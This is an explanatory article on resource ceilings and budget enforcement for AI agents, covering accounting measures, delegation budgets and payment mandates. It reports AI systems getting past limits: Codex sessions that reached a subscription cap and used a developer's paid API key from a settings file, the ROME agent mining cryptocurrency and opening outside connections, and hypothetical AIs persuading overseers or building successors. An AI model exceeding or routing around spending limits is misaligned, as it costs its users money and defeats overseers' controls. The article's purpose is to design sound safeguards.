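# Resource ceilings on AI plans that can draw on other people's resources

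## Resource ceilings and five meanings of "resources used"

A resource ceiling is a stated maximum on the money, computing, energy or materials that a plan may use, like the budget a household gives a builder. In work on AI safety, the plan is a course of action that an AI system proposes and submits for approval before anyone carries it out. The ceiling is meant to help a reviewer who may be unable to follow the plan well enough to predict its effects, because it has thousands of steps or depends on chemistry or software the reviewer does not understand. The resources a plan uses seem easier to check. Someone who cannot tell what a new drug factory will lead to can still refuse to let it cost more than a million dollars.

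This reasoning assumes that large effects need large inputs. That seems a fair rule of thumb for most projects, despite obvious exceptions such as a match that burns down a forest. It also fails, less obviously, when a plan can draw on other people's resources. An AI system with $100 and an email account can ask a thousand strangers for help, and whatever they give does not come out of the $100. An intermediary here is any person, firm, market or other AI system whose resources serve the plan without coming from the plan's allotted budget. Most of the difficulty with resource ceilings lies in deciding how much of what an intermediary supplies should count as the plan's own use.

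### Budgets in the open agency model

Ceilings of this kind fit naturally into the open agency model, which Eric Drexler set out in notes written at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford. Drexler observes that much writing on AI risk imagines a single agent that holds its own goals, makes its own plans (possibly in secret) and acts on them. He proposes splitting up that work. People give a goal as a prompt to generative models, such as large language models, which produce a range of competing proposals. Other systems criticise and compare the proposals and help people choose. Task-oriented agents then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, with schedules and budgets, while independent monitoring guides revisions to the plan.

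Under this arrangement, a plan is a description stored outside the system that wrote it. Other components have to be able to act on the description, so a human reader has at least a chance of understanding it, though Drexler attaches caveats to that. He adds that poorly explained plans are good candidates for rejection. Rejecting one does little harm, because the planning models produce many proposals and the process discards most of them.

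The budget can be part of the prompt, so that the planning model looks for a plan that fits, and it also binds the agents that do the work. Drexler presents it as part of his answer to the worry that AI systems will seek power. He argues that open-ended goals may motivate secret plans to gain power, whereas bounded tasks come with constraints on time and money. The scheme does not depend on weak planners, since his model describes roles, and one very capable system could fill any or all of them. It does depend on the budget being a real constraint, and Drexler does not specify whose resources a budget counts. His examples include building a factory and developing a drug, projects in which almost everything comes from suppliers, lenders and contractors.

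### Early proposals and doubts

The idea of writing such limits down as physical quantities is older. In 2010 a commenter on the web forum LessWrong, in the discussion under *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?*, noted that an obstacle can make an AI spend arbitrarily large resources on even a small goal. The commenter therefore suggested limiting what an AI may use up: 10 kilograms of matter, 10 megajoules of energy (a little under 3 kWh), no human lives, and nothing with a market value above $1,000. The commenter also raised the main objection, that sooner or later the AI would think of something to use up that nobody had anticipated. Corporations pose a similar problem, the commenter noted, but they at least operate at human speed. Ordinary design software avoids the problem because it can use only what its makers have explicitly let it try. A chip-design program adjusts the widths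 of transistors and does not hack into the production line, but an AI that can send any message to anyone has no such restriction.

*Limited AGI*, a wiki page by Eliezer Yudkowsky last updated in 2017, treats limiting an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with abilities across most fields, as promising but hard. Yudkowsky reasons that an AGI that only has to carry out tasks of limited scope may need only limited material and cognitive powers, which is one reason it could be safer than an AI that pursues long-term aims by itself. But more resources and ability help with almost any goal, so a drive to acquire them would appear throughout the system, and its designers would have to counter it everywhere. Engineers also can't simply build in a strong module for one subject and a weak one for another, because a general system's particular skills come from a shared architecture.

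*Task (AI goal)*, a companion page on Arbital, an online reference site about AI alignment, shows why a modest goal does not by itself limit effort. Its example is the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broomstick has to fill a cauldron. Suppose the broomstick scores 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by one o'clock and 0 otherwise, and that it picks whatever course of action has the highest expected score. A few buckets should be enough to reach the top score. But the broomstick's cameras might be faulty, or its memory corrupt, so the probability that the cauldron is full enough never reaches exactly 1. Another bucket might raise it from 0.999 to 0.9991, so the broomstick keeps fetching buckets and the workshop floods.

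The page's repair is to change the decision rule so that the broomstick accepts any course of action with at least a 95% chance of success. It can then fill the cauldron and stop, because it has no reason to keep spending resources. But flooding the whole workshop would also pass the 95% test, since the rule doesn't forbid excess effort. Adding a ceiling on inputs rules out such wasteful ways of meeting the goal.

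People disagree about how much a ceiling can do when the goal is open-ended. *The advantage of not being open-ended*, a LessWrong post from 2018, recommended giving a program a fixed budget of processor cycles. A reader replied that a program with an open-ended goal will in effect search for ways around the budget, such as building a successor on another computer, talking its owners into changing their minds or exploiting a bug, and the owners can only hope that the search fails. The reader concluded that the goal itself should need only limited resources. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler grants that systems which persistently pursue unbounded goals would favour acquiring resources and might circumvent constraints, but he points out that developers optimise models for performance on tasks, not for the model's own persistence. If he is right, a ceiling mostly has to catch carelessness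 and accidents, but if the 2018 reader's scenario is closer to the truth, it has to hold against a capable system that is trying to get around it.

One proposed safeguard is for the AI to consult its user. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes an AI that follows human orders, each achievable with a bounded amount of effort and resources, and that can query its user before and during the work. Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* gives the example of an AI ordered to paint every car on Earth pink, which should not want to control more than the job requires and should check with the user before it takes over any new resource. In the discussion under *Task-directed AGI*, a critic objected that involving a human in every medium- or long-term decision would quickly become impractical. The objection is a strong one here because any sizable project acquires new resources every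 day. A user who wants to hear only about the important ones has to set a threshold, which requires defining what to count.

### Four routes to other people's resources

A plan can draw on resources beyond its budget by borrowing, persuading, contracting or trading. Borrowing provides something the plan must later repay or return, such as a $50,000 loan to a system with $1,000. Persuading brings in gifts, favours and free labour, as when a system writes to a charity and the charity sends a van. Contracting lets the plan use somebody else's equipment for a fee, as when a surveying firm charges $500 and uses its own aircraft. Trading increases the budget itself, as when a system buys and resells goods until its $1,000 has become $20,000.

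All four appear in some form in the early discussions, often as asides. The 2018 post warns of a program that sends part of its problem to another computer and classifies what comes back as data, so it doesn't count the processor cycles the other computer used. The post also describes executives on a team-building course who have to cross a pretend river on pieces of cardboard. One group might turn some of the cardboard into a currency, hold an auction and pay some members to carry the others. The rules don't mention money because the designer never thought of it. Arbital's list of open problems includes an AI that is asked how it might paint cars pink and works out how to persuade its programmers to do the painting.

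The system might also build its own intermediary. *Tackling the subagent problem* points out that an imperfect definition of a subagent gives an AI an excuse to create one that falls outside the definition, and that attempts to limit an agent's power face the same difficulty. An AI could get around a definition of "resource" in the same way. If the rule counts only cash, leases and favours become attractive only because the rule doesn't count them.

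### One water pump, counted five ways

Suppose a clinic asks an AI system for a plan to install a water pump, and sets ceilings of $10,000 and 2,000 kWh. To carry out the plan, the system pays $8,000 in cash and arranges a $30,000 lease on a storage tank. It persuades a manufacturer to donate a pump worth $25,000, and it recruits volunteers who put in 200 hours of work worth $15 an hour. The clinic also has a $200,000 credit line that the system could use but has not used. Work on site takes 500 kWh of electricity, and making the equipment took another 12,000 kWh in other people's factories. Whether the plan stayed within its ceilings depends on which of five quantities the clinic meant to limit.

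| Measure | What it counts | The pump plan |
|---|---|---|
| Own-account use | What the plan draws from its allotted budget | $8,000; 500 kWh |
| Committed use | Own-account use plus everything the plan has borrowed, leased or promised to pay | $8,000 + $30,000 = $38,000 |
| Contributed use | Committed use plus what others give or lend free of charge because the plan asked for it or induced it | $38,000 + $25,000 + $3,000 = $66,000 |
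| Upstream use | Resources consumed elsewhere to make what the plan buys or receives | 12,000 kWh, for a total of 12,500 kWh with the site |
| Reach | Everything the plan could call on, whether or not it does | $66,000 + $2,000 unspent + $200,000 undrawn credit = $268,000 |

Measured by own-account use, the plan is well within both limits, and a bank statement and an electricity meter are enough to confirm it. But only $2,000 of the budget remains and the lease will cost $30,000, so the clinic will have to find another $28,000 outside the budget or default. *BAGEN* (2026), a study of whether AI agents can estimate their own budgets, includes this kind of pressure in its framework. It separates an agent's internal budget, the computing its reasoning uses, from its external budget, the costs it commits in its surroundings, and gives the example of drawing credit, which helps cash in the short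 term but creates repayment pressure later. Committed use is also practical because it stays stable over time. Each lease instalment the clinic pays turns a promise into cash spent and leaves the $38,000 total unchanged, whereas own-account use starts low and rises with each payment.

Contributed use is more contentious. If the clinic set its ceiling to protect its bank balance, there is a good case for leaving gifts out, since it will never be billed for the donated pump. A reviewer who set the ceiling because the plan's effects were unpredictable has reason to count them. A donated pump moves as much water as a purchased one, and an AI system that can assemble $28,000 of goods and labour by asking for them can do more than its cash alone would allow. The total is still imprecise, because someone has to put a price on the volunteers' time, and $15 an hour would be far too low for an engineer.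 The definition also covers only contributions that the system caused. It excludes a neighbour who would have come without the system's appeal, and the clinic may be unable to tell which neighbours those are.

Reach raises the opposite problem, because most of it is money that nobody has spent. It matters if the reviewer worries about what the system could do after something goes wrong, because a plan that has used $8,000 sensibly can still draw $200,000 the next morning. To keep reach under $10,000, the clinic would have to close or block the credit line before the work began, which it could do without understanding the plan. But the $268,000 includes only gifts already received and credit already available. The amount a persuasive system could obtain from people it has not yet written to has no obvious upper bound, and any figure for it would be a guess. Reach is therefore easiest to limit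 by restricting what gives access to resources, such as accounts, credit lines and the ability to send messages.

Whether the plan met its energy ceiling depends on which measure is used. The site used a quarter of its 2,000 kWh allowance, but the plan as a whole used more than six times the allowance. A ceiling that counts only the energy metered on site can push plans towards ready-made goods. If the clinic's workers had cast the pump housing themselves, the furnace's energy would have appeared on the clinic's meter, but a manufacturer cast it, so the meter didn't record that energy. The same happens with materials, because the ore and scrap used to make a kilogram of finished steel never arrive on site. It also happens with computing, because a system under a computing ceiling can send the hard part of its problem to another company's model and get back a short answer, using almost none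 of its own allowance.

Money is different because a price already includes the costs of earlier production. The pump manufacturer has to recover what it paid for steel, electricity and wages from its customers, so adding its electricity bill to the $25,000 price would count the electricity twice. This holds only where the price covers the cost. A supplier that sells at a loss, or offers a free allowance of computing to attract customers, is giving away part of the resource, and that part belongs under contributed use at its market value. A money ceiling is also a poor substitute for an energy ceiling, because the price includes the cost of the electricity but doesn't show how many kilowatt-hours were used.

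### Checking before, during and after

A reviewer can check resource use by reading the plan beforehand, metering during the work, or auditing the accounts afterwards.

The 2018 post gives a worked example of the check beforehand. The owner of a program that can improve other programs, including itself, wants it to improve a chess program. The owner sets a combined budget of 10,000,000 processor cycles for improving itself and then the chess program. The program first gets 10,000 cycles to propose how to divide the larger sum between the two, and it must then stop and wait for approval. Because the budget is finite and uses a single unit, the decision is simple, and a reviewer less capable than the program has a reasonable chance of understanding it. The pause also lets the reviewer notice if the program has begun to redefine "cycles". In the pump example, a reviewer reading the plan should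 find the lease and might find an intention to look for donors. The credit line will probably be missing because the plan doesn't use it, so the reviewer has to find it in the clinic's accounts.

All of this depends on the plan's forecast being roughly right. *BAGEN* reports that AI agents' single estimates of a budget were systematically optimistic, and that their first-turn estimates did not match their later ones. A reviewer should expect the same of a plan's numbers, even when the plan is not deceptive.

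Metering a plan while it runs replaces the forecast with a count of the resources used. *RSIGym* (2026), an environment for testing AI systems that do research on improving AI, gives each research agent a total budget. Before a service carries out a call, it checks the remaining balance with a separate authorization service, and it records the cost when the work is done. When the balance runs out, the agent can do nothing more that costs money, and the environment stops any training run in progress. This kind of checkpoint is a gateway, meaning that it sits outside the AI system's control and every payment or other metered action must pass through it. The agent can see its balance at any time, so deciding how to spend it is part of the research problem.

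The case for a hard cutoff is strong. *Agent Contracts* describes a research system from late 2025 in which two of four agents fell into a loop of asking each other for clarification, which went on for eleven days before anyone noticed. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) trains agents to keep within changing budgets, but acknowledges that a strict budget in deployment still requires a cutoff. Its experiments used simulated environments and fixed the definition of the resource at the start of each episode, so they offer no evidence about agents that could find more of it. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) argues that a cutoff alone is too blunt, because stopping an agent may throw away plans and knowledge it has built up. It proposes enforcement that predicts use and intervenes early, together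 with agents that simplify their approach or negotiate for more resources as the budget runs low. Negotiating with the user who set the ceiling seems harmless, since the user can refuse, but an agent could use the same skill on a lender or a donor to get around the ceiling.

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) proves that if every step that changes anything uses at least a fixed minimum of the budget, and the budget never regenerates, then the number of such steps cannot exceed the initial budget divided by the minimum cost. With $10,000 and at least $5 a step, a system can take at most 2,000 such steps, because the balance cannot fall below zero. The bound is no longer guaranteed if either condition fails. A loan paid into the budget regenerates it, and so does a profitable trade unless the ceiling counts every purchase in full and ignores income from sales. An email asking for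 a free pump costs next to nothing, so it can fall below the minimum. If the system hands part of its task to a sub-agent, an AI process that it starts itself, the bound holds only if the parent and its sub-agents stay within one total, a rule called budget conservation.

An audit afterwards can use evidence that did not exist earlier, such as the signed lease, the delivery note for the pump, the volunteers' timesheets and perhaps the manufacturer's energy records. It is likely to give the most reliable figures for contributed and upstream use. It cannot undo the spending, but it can inform the next plan and lead to consequences for whoever was responsible. It also needs records that the AI system did not produce, such as the leasing company's and the pump manufacturer's own books. A commenter on Arbital recalls hearing from the researcher Chelsea Finn about a robot that was learning to put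 a block into a slot. The robot placed the block so that it looked in its own camera images as if it were in the slot, when it was far away. The commenter remembers that the researchers solved this by adding data on the positions of the robot's joints. The story is second-hand and concerns a small experiment, but an auditor of the pump plan who had only the system's own expense log could be misled in much the same way.

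## Dividing one budget among many AI agents

An AI agent with a large task often starts sub-agents to do parts of it, and those sub-agents may start others. If a user allows $100 for the whole job, budget conservation requires each agent's own spending plus the budgets it gives its sub-agents to stay within its share of the $100. Several systems published in 2026 enforce this rule. The arithmetic is simple, but keeping the totals accurate is harder when many agents spend at once, because an agent may not know what an action costs until it is over, and a payment that seems to have failed may go through an hour later.

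### The overruns behind this work

Most of the overruns that led to these systems are mundane. A program that retries a failed request may spend a few cents each time, and it keeps going until somebody sees the bill. *Agent Contracts* describes an eleven-day loop that cost $47,000. The agents' team had set no budget limit and did not monitor costs during the run.

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases of this kind from 2023 to 2026. They come from public bug reports about 21 frameworks, the software libraries that developers use to build agents, and each is backed by a quoted statement from a user or maintainer. Another 47 entries are not overruns. In most, a maintainer acknowledges that a framework lacks a way to limit spending, or a user asks for one. Two people classified the reports independently. They agreed closely on which ones were confirmed overruns but much less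 on the causes, so Khan treats the division into eight causes as exploratory. The catalogue can't show how common overruns are, because Khan went looking for them and because it leaves out companies that keep their bug reports private.

Eleven of the incidents involve a mistake that arises only when agents share a budget. Suppose $10 remains and two sub-agents each want to make an $8 call. If both read the balance at the same moment, both go ahead, and the system spends $16. Programmers call this a race. Khan reproduced it in Python with sub-agents running concurrently, and the system overspent in all 30 trials. With a locked counter, which makes the second sub-agent wait until the first has recorded its spending, the system never overspent in 30 trials.

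Khan's own remedy is a budget that cannot be copied. In Rust, a developer can define a budget that a program may use only once, so that giving part of it to a sub-agent takes that part away from the parent. A program that tries to spend the same budget twice will not compile, and the developer finds the mistake before the agents run. A correct lock gives the same result while the program runs, and for a single agent a four-line Python counter also never overspent. The design therefore only helps teams whose programmers might forget the lock. Khan estimates that this design could have prevented about 12 of the catalogue's 110 entries at the source, the ones where a framework had no spending cap. In the others, a working cap would have limited the damage without removing the cause.

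### Conservation in Agent Contracts

In *Agent Contracts*, Qing Ye and Jing Tan write the limits into a contract that the agent receives with its task. The contract lists what the agent will receive and must deliver, which tools it may use, how much of each resource it may consume, how long it may run and what counts as success. Resources can include tokens (the pieces of text that language models read and write, which providers charge for), web searches, computing time and dollars. The contract ends when the agent uses up its allowance of any one resource.

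When an agent delegates, it gives its sub-agents smaller contracts, and for every resource the limits in those contracts may not add up to more than the agent's own limit. Ye and Tan suggest reserving 10–15% of the total for coordination and surprises. With a budget of 100,000 tokens and a 10% reserve, three sub-agents with equal shares get 30,000 each. If one finishes after using 18,000, its unused 12,000 tokens are added to the reserve, which then holds 22,000 for a sub-agent that needs more. A very capable sub-agent can delegate to others at its own discretion, but only by dividing its own budget.

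Ye and Tan tested iteration limits on 70 programming problems, 31 easy and 39 of medium difficulty. One agent wrote code, and another tested it and asked for revisions. The agents attempted every problem twice, once under a contract that allowed 50,000 tokens and at most three rounds, and once with no token limit and up to six rounds.

| | Without a contract | With a contract |
|---|---|---|
| Mean tokens per problem | 34,606 | 3,461 |
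| Mean rounds | 3.00 | 1.71 |
| Problems solved | 60.0% | 52.9% |

The token ceiling can't have caused much of the 90% saving, because the average run under contract used only about 7% of its 50,000 tokens. Without a contract, the spread between runs was more than twice the average, which suggests that a few very long runs account for much of the difference. The three-round limit probably cut those short. The agents under contract also saw their remaining budget in their instructions, and the experiment can't separate the effect of seeing it from the effect of the limits. The contracts may also have reduced the number of problems solved, which was 37 with them and 42 without. That gap could easily be chance (p = 0.13), but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real drop.

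The conservation test used 50 research topics. A researcher, an analyst and a report writer worked on each topic in turn under a shared limit of 100,000 tokens, and the researcher could make at most six web searches. *Agent Contracts* reports no violations of the conservation rule, though in one run an agent with a limit of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the system halted it. This didn't count as a violation because the rule in the experiment required only that the budgets handed out add up to no more than the total, not that each agent stay within its share.

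### Why a single call can go over

An agent can use more tokens than it was allocated because language model providers report how many tokens a call used only after it finishes. A monitor that adds up these reports can therefore act only between calls. If an agent with 2,000 tokens left starts a call that uses 20,000, the monitor will stop it only from making another. Ye and Tan acknowledge this and conclude that their limits mainly protect against token use that builds up over many calls. To stop a call partway, they would need providers to offer features such as guaranteed limits on reserved tokens.

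An agent can avoid the problem by budgeting for the most each call could cost. Khan's system estimates that maximum before each call, sets it aside, and refuses the call if it exceeds the remaining budget. When the call ends, the system returns the unspent amount to the budget. In 382 live sessions with commercial models, provider-reported spending never exceeded the cap.

Reserving money before each call leaves some of it idle. Khan's standard estimate reserves four to six times what calls turn out to cost. If an agent has $1 left and reserves 50 cents for calls that cost 10 cents, it can run only two at once, though it could afford ten. A business that runs 1,000 sessions a day at 50 cents each would tie up $3,000 a day to pay for $500 of use. Counting the tokens exactly beforehand brings the reservation close to the true cost but adds one to two seconds to every call. The reservation also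 fails for models that reason at length before answering, because providers charge for that hidden reasoning and the usual limit on answer length does not cover it. For those models, Khan recommends relying first on the provider's own controls.

### Checking the shares before any agent starts

Reservations protect the budget one call at a time, but a reviewer who has to approve a plan would rather know in advance that the agents together can't exceed the ceiling. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (Talluri, Anne and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that runs before the first call to a model. It goes through the tree of planned agents once, adds up the budgets at each level, and rejects the plan if any parent has allocated more than its own budget.

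An orchestrator, the agent that divides up the work, might have $100 and give $50 to a researcher agent and $30 to a programmer agent, keeping $20 for its own calls. A counter stops each agent at its own limit, so the total can't pass $100. If the orchestrator had promised $50 and $60, a check would have rejected the plan before any agent spent anything.

The proof extends this to trees of any size by induction, working from the bottom up. Let u(A) be what agent A spends itself, U(A) what A and every agent below it spend together, and B(A) its budget. An agent with no sub-agents can't pass its own limit, so for it U(A) ≤ B(A). Now take an agent whose sub-agents C already satisfy this. Then:

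U(A) = u(A) + ΣU(C) ≤ u(A) + ΣB(C) ≤ B(A)

The first inequality holds because each sub-agent, together with everything below it, stays within its budget. The second is the conservation rule. Suppose the researcher in the example gives two helpers $25 and $15 of its $50 and keeps $10. The same calculation shows that the three of them can't spend more than $50, and the orchestrator's sum doesn't depend on anything else about them. Retrying a failed task doesn't break the bound, because the retry draws on the same budget.

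The term u(A) counts the orchestrator's own use. Without it, the orchestrator could give its sub-agents all $100 and then spend another $20 itself. In their proof, Talluri and colleagues point out this gap and close it by including u(A). Their worked example limits six things at once, and its three sub-agents together receive 30 rounds of work and 100 tool calls, exactly what the orchestrator has. That satisfies the rule with u(A) included only if the orchestrator does no rounds of its own, as might be the case if it is ordinary software that hands out tasks.

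The check needs only a list of agents and their budgets, so a reviewer who can't follow the plan can still use it. But it covers only agents that appear in the plan. If an agent adds more agents partway through, the system has to repeat the check, much as *Agent Contracts* does when it issues each new contract.

The proof also assumes that the cost of each tool call is known in advance, which is usually not true for language models. Talluri and colleagues say that with variable costs the bound holds on average, and they sketch a limit on the chance of a large overrun. With their figures of 50 steps and at most 6,000 tokens a step, their formula puts the chance of going 100,000 tokens over at less than 0.002%. For an overrun of 10,000 tokens, it gives only an upper limit of about 90%, which is too loose to be useful. Reserving the maximum for each call would restore the firm bound, but it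 would leave money idle, as Khan measured. The experiments don't show how well the check works in practice, because they mostly test how well the system chooses a team for each programming task, on synthetic tests, and only five multi-step pipelines exercised the budgets.

### Ceilings that only shrink

Money and tokens are a poor measure of the harm an agent could do with its permissions. Deleting a customer database may take only 50 tokens. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) therefore sets six ceilings at the start of a session, and only one, on computing cost, is a resource limit in the usual sense. The others cover how long a chain of delegation may get, how many irreversible actions agents may take, how sensitive the data they touch may be, how far they may combine actions across domains, and their "blast radius", a running total of potential damage. Software outside the model keeps the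 totals. The agent can't negotiate the ceilings, and a sub-agent's ceilings can never be higher than its parent's.

For the blast radius, the people who run the system give each resource a score between 0 and 1. Suppose the ceiling is 0.8 and the orchestrator has already used 0.3. It may still touch any permitted resource that scores 0.5 or less. If it then starts a sub-agent with a ceiling of 0.7, the sub-agent inherits the 0.3 already used and may touch only permitted resources that score 0.4 or less. The sub-agent can't open a database that scores 0.45, though the orchestrator still could. Muruaga proves that the set of resources an agent can touch never grows from one step of the chain to the next, because the list of permitted resources never gets longer, the ceiling never rises and the amount already used never falls.

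If an attacker takes over a sub-agent, this limits the damage to what that sub-agent could touch. But the theorem covers only a single chain of delegation, so it doesn't replace conservation when an agent has several sub-agents side by side. If the only rule were that ceilings may not rise, an orchestrator with $100 could give ten sub-agents $90 each. Each ceiling would be lower than the orchestrator's, but together the sub-agents could spend $900. Preventing this requires a shared running total or budgets that don't overlap. Signed payment authorisations can have the same problem, since several agents may hold copies of one authorisation.

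Muruaga tested the system as if the model had already been compromised, by inserting an attacker's action immediately after the agent's first legitimate one. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and banking tasks, the rate of data theft fell from between 75% and 100% to zero. Much of that drop came from a separate rule that forbids certain combinations of actions, such as reading confidential documents and then emailing someone outside. The controls also reduced the agents' performance on legitimate tasks by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in the other.

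### How a grant of two payments yields three

Each system described so far is designed as if it can always determine whether an action happened. When agents run on different machines and act through other companies' services, it often can't do so for a while. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) shows how agents can then exceed a ceiling even though every budget adds up. A user authorises two payments. A coordinator assigns one to worker A and one to worker B, and then A's connection fails.

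| Event | Payments the system thinks it can still make | Payments made |
|---|---|---|
| The coordinator gives A and B one payment each | 2 | 0 |
| B pays | 1 | 1 |
| A sets its payment aside and sends the request, but no reply arrives | 0 | 1 |
| The controller decides that A has died and refunds its payment | 1 | 1 |
| B spends the refund | 0 | 2 |
| A's original request goes through | 0 | 3 |

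Each step looks reasonable on its own, and the check by Talluri and colleagues would have passed the plan because the coordinator never handed out more than two payments. The mistake is the refund, because the controller treated a missing reply as proof that A's payment had failed.

Zhu and Wang's remedy is to keep an uncertain payment charged against the budget until someone finds out what happened to it. Before A sends its request, the system moves the payment into a category called quarantine, and it does not leave just because time has passed. A confirmed receipt turns it into a completed payment. Reliable proof that the request had no effect and can no longer have one makes the amount available again. If nobody can ever find out, the system writes the amount off and never spends it.

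This gives an equation that should hold at every moment:

available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + committed + forfeited = issued

"In transit" means budget on its way from one agent to another, and "committed" means spent. In the example, once B has paid and A has stopped responding, one payment is committed and one is in quarantine, so none of the two-payment budget is available. The system therefore refuses B's request for a second payment. If A's payment later goes through, the total is two, as the user intended.

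A balanced ledger could still miss a payment, so Zhu and Wang also require every real action to correspond to exactly one charge in the ledger. Each request therefore carries an identifying key. If A loses its connection and sends the same request again, the service can recognise the repeat and doesn't pay twice. The limit then applies to settled charges plus the highest possible charge for anything uncertain. With a $100 budget, $60 settled and one uncertain payment of up to $30, the agents can spend only $10 more.

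Zhu and Wang also deal with agents that have more than one parent. A reviewer might receive work from two branches, each of which passes along a reference to the same $20. A system that added the references together would wrongly give the reviewer $40. A similar problem arises when machines lose contact. If two groups of agents share the last dollar and can't reach each other, neither can tell whether the other has spent it, so a group that would go ahead when the dollar is free would also go ahead when it is already gone. The only safe way to let both groups keep working is to divide the money between them before the connection fails.

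This design also leaves some budget unused. If five calls under a permit for 100 paid calls are in quarantine and nobody can resolve them, the permit effectively covers only 95. That seems acceptable for payments, where an overrun may be irreversible, but less so for cheap web searches. Zhu and Wang checked the design by having software explore the possible sequences of events in small models, and by crashing two cooperating processes at awkward moments. They also planted faults, including a version that refunds after a timeout, which the tests caught. They have no evidence from a deployed system, and their protocol does not guarantee that every uncertain payment will eventually be resolved.

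### When work goes around the gateway

These bounds hold only if every protected action passes through the gateway, a property security engineers call complete mediation. Zhu and Wang explicitly assume this in their proofs, and they also assume that the software that issues budgets, stores balances and checks receipts can be trusted. The agents don't have to be trusted, because they can propose a payment or ask again but can't change a balance. Muruaga puts the controls outside the model for a similar reason, since a model can ignore an instruction such as "always ask before deleting". If an agent has some other way to pay, the proofs still hold for everything that passes through the gateway, but the ceiling no longer limits total spending.

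A developer described an ordinary example of this on OpenAI's user forum, in a post titled *My codex session hit its subscription limit* (2026). In July 2026 the developer divided a large job of analysing images and videos among ten sessions of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and told each to keep going until its share was done. The sessions ran on a subscription with a usage limit, and when one reached it, the program displayed the date on which the session could resume. By then the session had written scripts that called OpenAI's models through a different service, which charges by the token. The scripts took the key for that service from a settings file in the same folder, which belonged to the developer's own application. The developer had prohibited use of the ChatGPT website but hadn't thought to mention the paid service.

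By the developer's account, the scripts made 1,917 requests on 19 July and used 62.2 million tokens, at a cost of about $453. The bill for July was $812.47, although the developer had set a $600 monthly spending limit on the paid account. Google also charged for some of the work, because the scripts could call its models with a key in the same file.

Codex's own request log contained only its subscription traffic, because the calls came from scripts that Codex had started as separate programs. The developer found out from the billing page. This is one person's account, and part of the evidence is in files that the developer has described but not published in full. The mechanism is plausible, though, and OpenAI's support staff told the developer that scripts which call the paid service with a key would be billed this way. The subscription limit worked as intended and stopped the subscription,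 but the agent then drew on another account that its instructions neither permitted nor ruled out. In the terms used for the water pump, its own-account use stayed within the limit while the job as a whole went far beyond it.

Neither the arithmetic of conservation nor Khan's uncopyable budget would have caught this, and a better rule for dividing money among agents would not have helped, because the scripts never requested a share of the budget. The developer later concluded that either the provider must enforce a budget for each key or the agent must be unable to read the keys. In the second arrangement, the gateway holds the keys and makes the paid calls, so a script that bypasses the gateway can't make them. Another forum user remarked that the system had in effect treated access to a paid account as permission to spend from it.

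Operating-system researchers worked on a related problem in the 1990s. A computer would normally charge processor time to whichever program was running. But one web server program might serve hundreds of customers, and the operating system did some of the work on its behalf, so it was hard to tell how much each customer had used. In 1999 Gaurav Banga, Peter Druschel and Jeffrey Mogul proposed "resource containers", which charge an activity for everything done on its behalf, whichever program does it. Applied to Codex, this would charge the job for the scripts as well as the agent. But a container on the developer's machine would have measured the scripts' own processor time, which was probably small. The expensive computing took place in other companies' data centres, so only their bills or a gateway on the network could record it.

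A ceiling's unit matters as much as its coverage. A team linked to Alibaba trained ROME, a programming agent, to carry out tasks on real computers. During training, the team found that ROME had used some of its graphics processors to mine cryptocurrency and had opened a connection to a computer outside the system, though nobody had asked it to do either. According to the team's technical report, the alert came from the cloud provider's firewall, which detected suspicious network traffic. A token budget would have counted the commands that started the mining, perhaps a few hundred tokens, but not the hours of processor time that followed. A ceiling on the processor time used by each training task would have had a better chance of catching the mining, and so would a rule that blocked unapproved outside connections.

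Some actions do pass through the gateway but still bring in resources that the ledger doesn't count. Zhu and Wang allow budgets for numbers of actions as well as for money, such as a limit of 20 changes an agent may make to a live system. A clinic could likewise allow its pump-buying agent five emails, divided among its sub-agents, and conservation would guarantee that they send no more than five in total. If one of those emails brought in the donated pump, the ledger would have no entry for the pump.

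## Signed spending limits for AI agents that buy and hire

A seller cannot see the buyer's own ledger, so it needs another way to check an AI agent's spending limit. Card systems also assume that a person presses the "buy" button. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to address both problems. The user signs a statement of what the agent may buy and how much it may pay. The agent presents this statement to the seller and the payment companies, whose software checks the purchase against it. Google has since contributed AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for sign-in standards, whose payments working group has chairs from Mastercard and Visa.

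### How an approval reaches the seller

AP2's term for a signed statement is a "mandate". A checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the seller, while a payment mandate covers the money and goes to the companies that handle it. As AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* explains, either can be open or closed. An open mandate sets conditions, such as a list of sellers or a maximum price, and a closed mandate records one particular purchase. Users who are present can look at the final basket and sign the closed mandates themselves. Users who want the agent to shop without them sign open mandates in advance, which is much like approving a plan under a ceiling. In version 0.2 of the protocol, this second arrangement works as follows:

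1. The user describes the task, and the agent drafts the open mandates.
2. A "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary software with no language model, shows the drafts to the user. The user consents, for example with a fingerprint, and the software signs the drafts with a key that belongs to the user or to the agent's provider. The mandates name the agent's own key, so no other program can use them.
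3. The agent fills a basket, and the seller signs a checkout that lists the goods and the price.
4. The agent signs closed mandates for that checkout. Both contain a hash, a short code computed from the checkout, which would no longer match if anyone altered it.
5. The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to a credential provider, such as the user's digital wallet. If the purchase meets the conditions, the wallet issues a payment token for it. The wallet may also share the mandate with the card network.
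6. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandates to the seller. The seller's software checks the goods against the user's conditions and starts the payment.
7. The seller's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout. The processor and the seller then issue signed receipts.

AP2's *Payment Mandate* lets a user set an amount range, which limits a single payment, and a budget, which limits the total when the agent may pay repeatedly. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the wallet must check these limits before it releases a token, and the card network must also check them if it takes part. The seller has no spending limit to check, because AP2's conditions for checkout mandates cover only the permitted sellers and goods. All the conditions are optional, so a user who signs a payment mandate without an amount range or a budget has set no spending limit.

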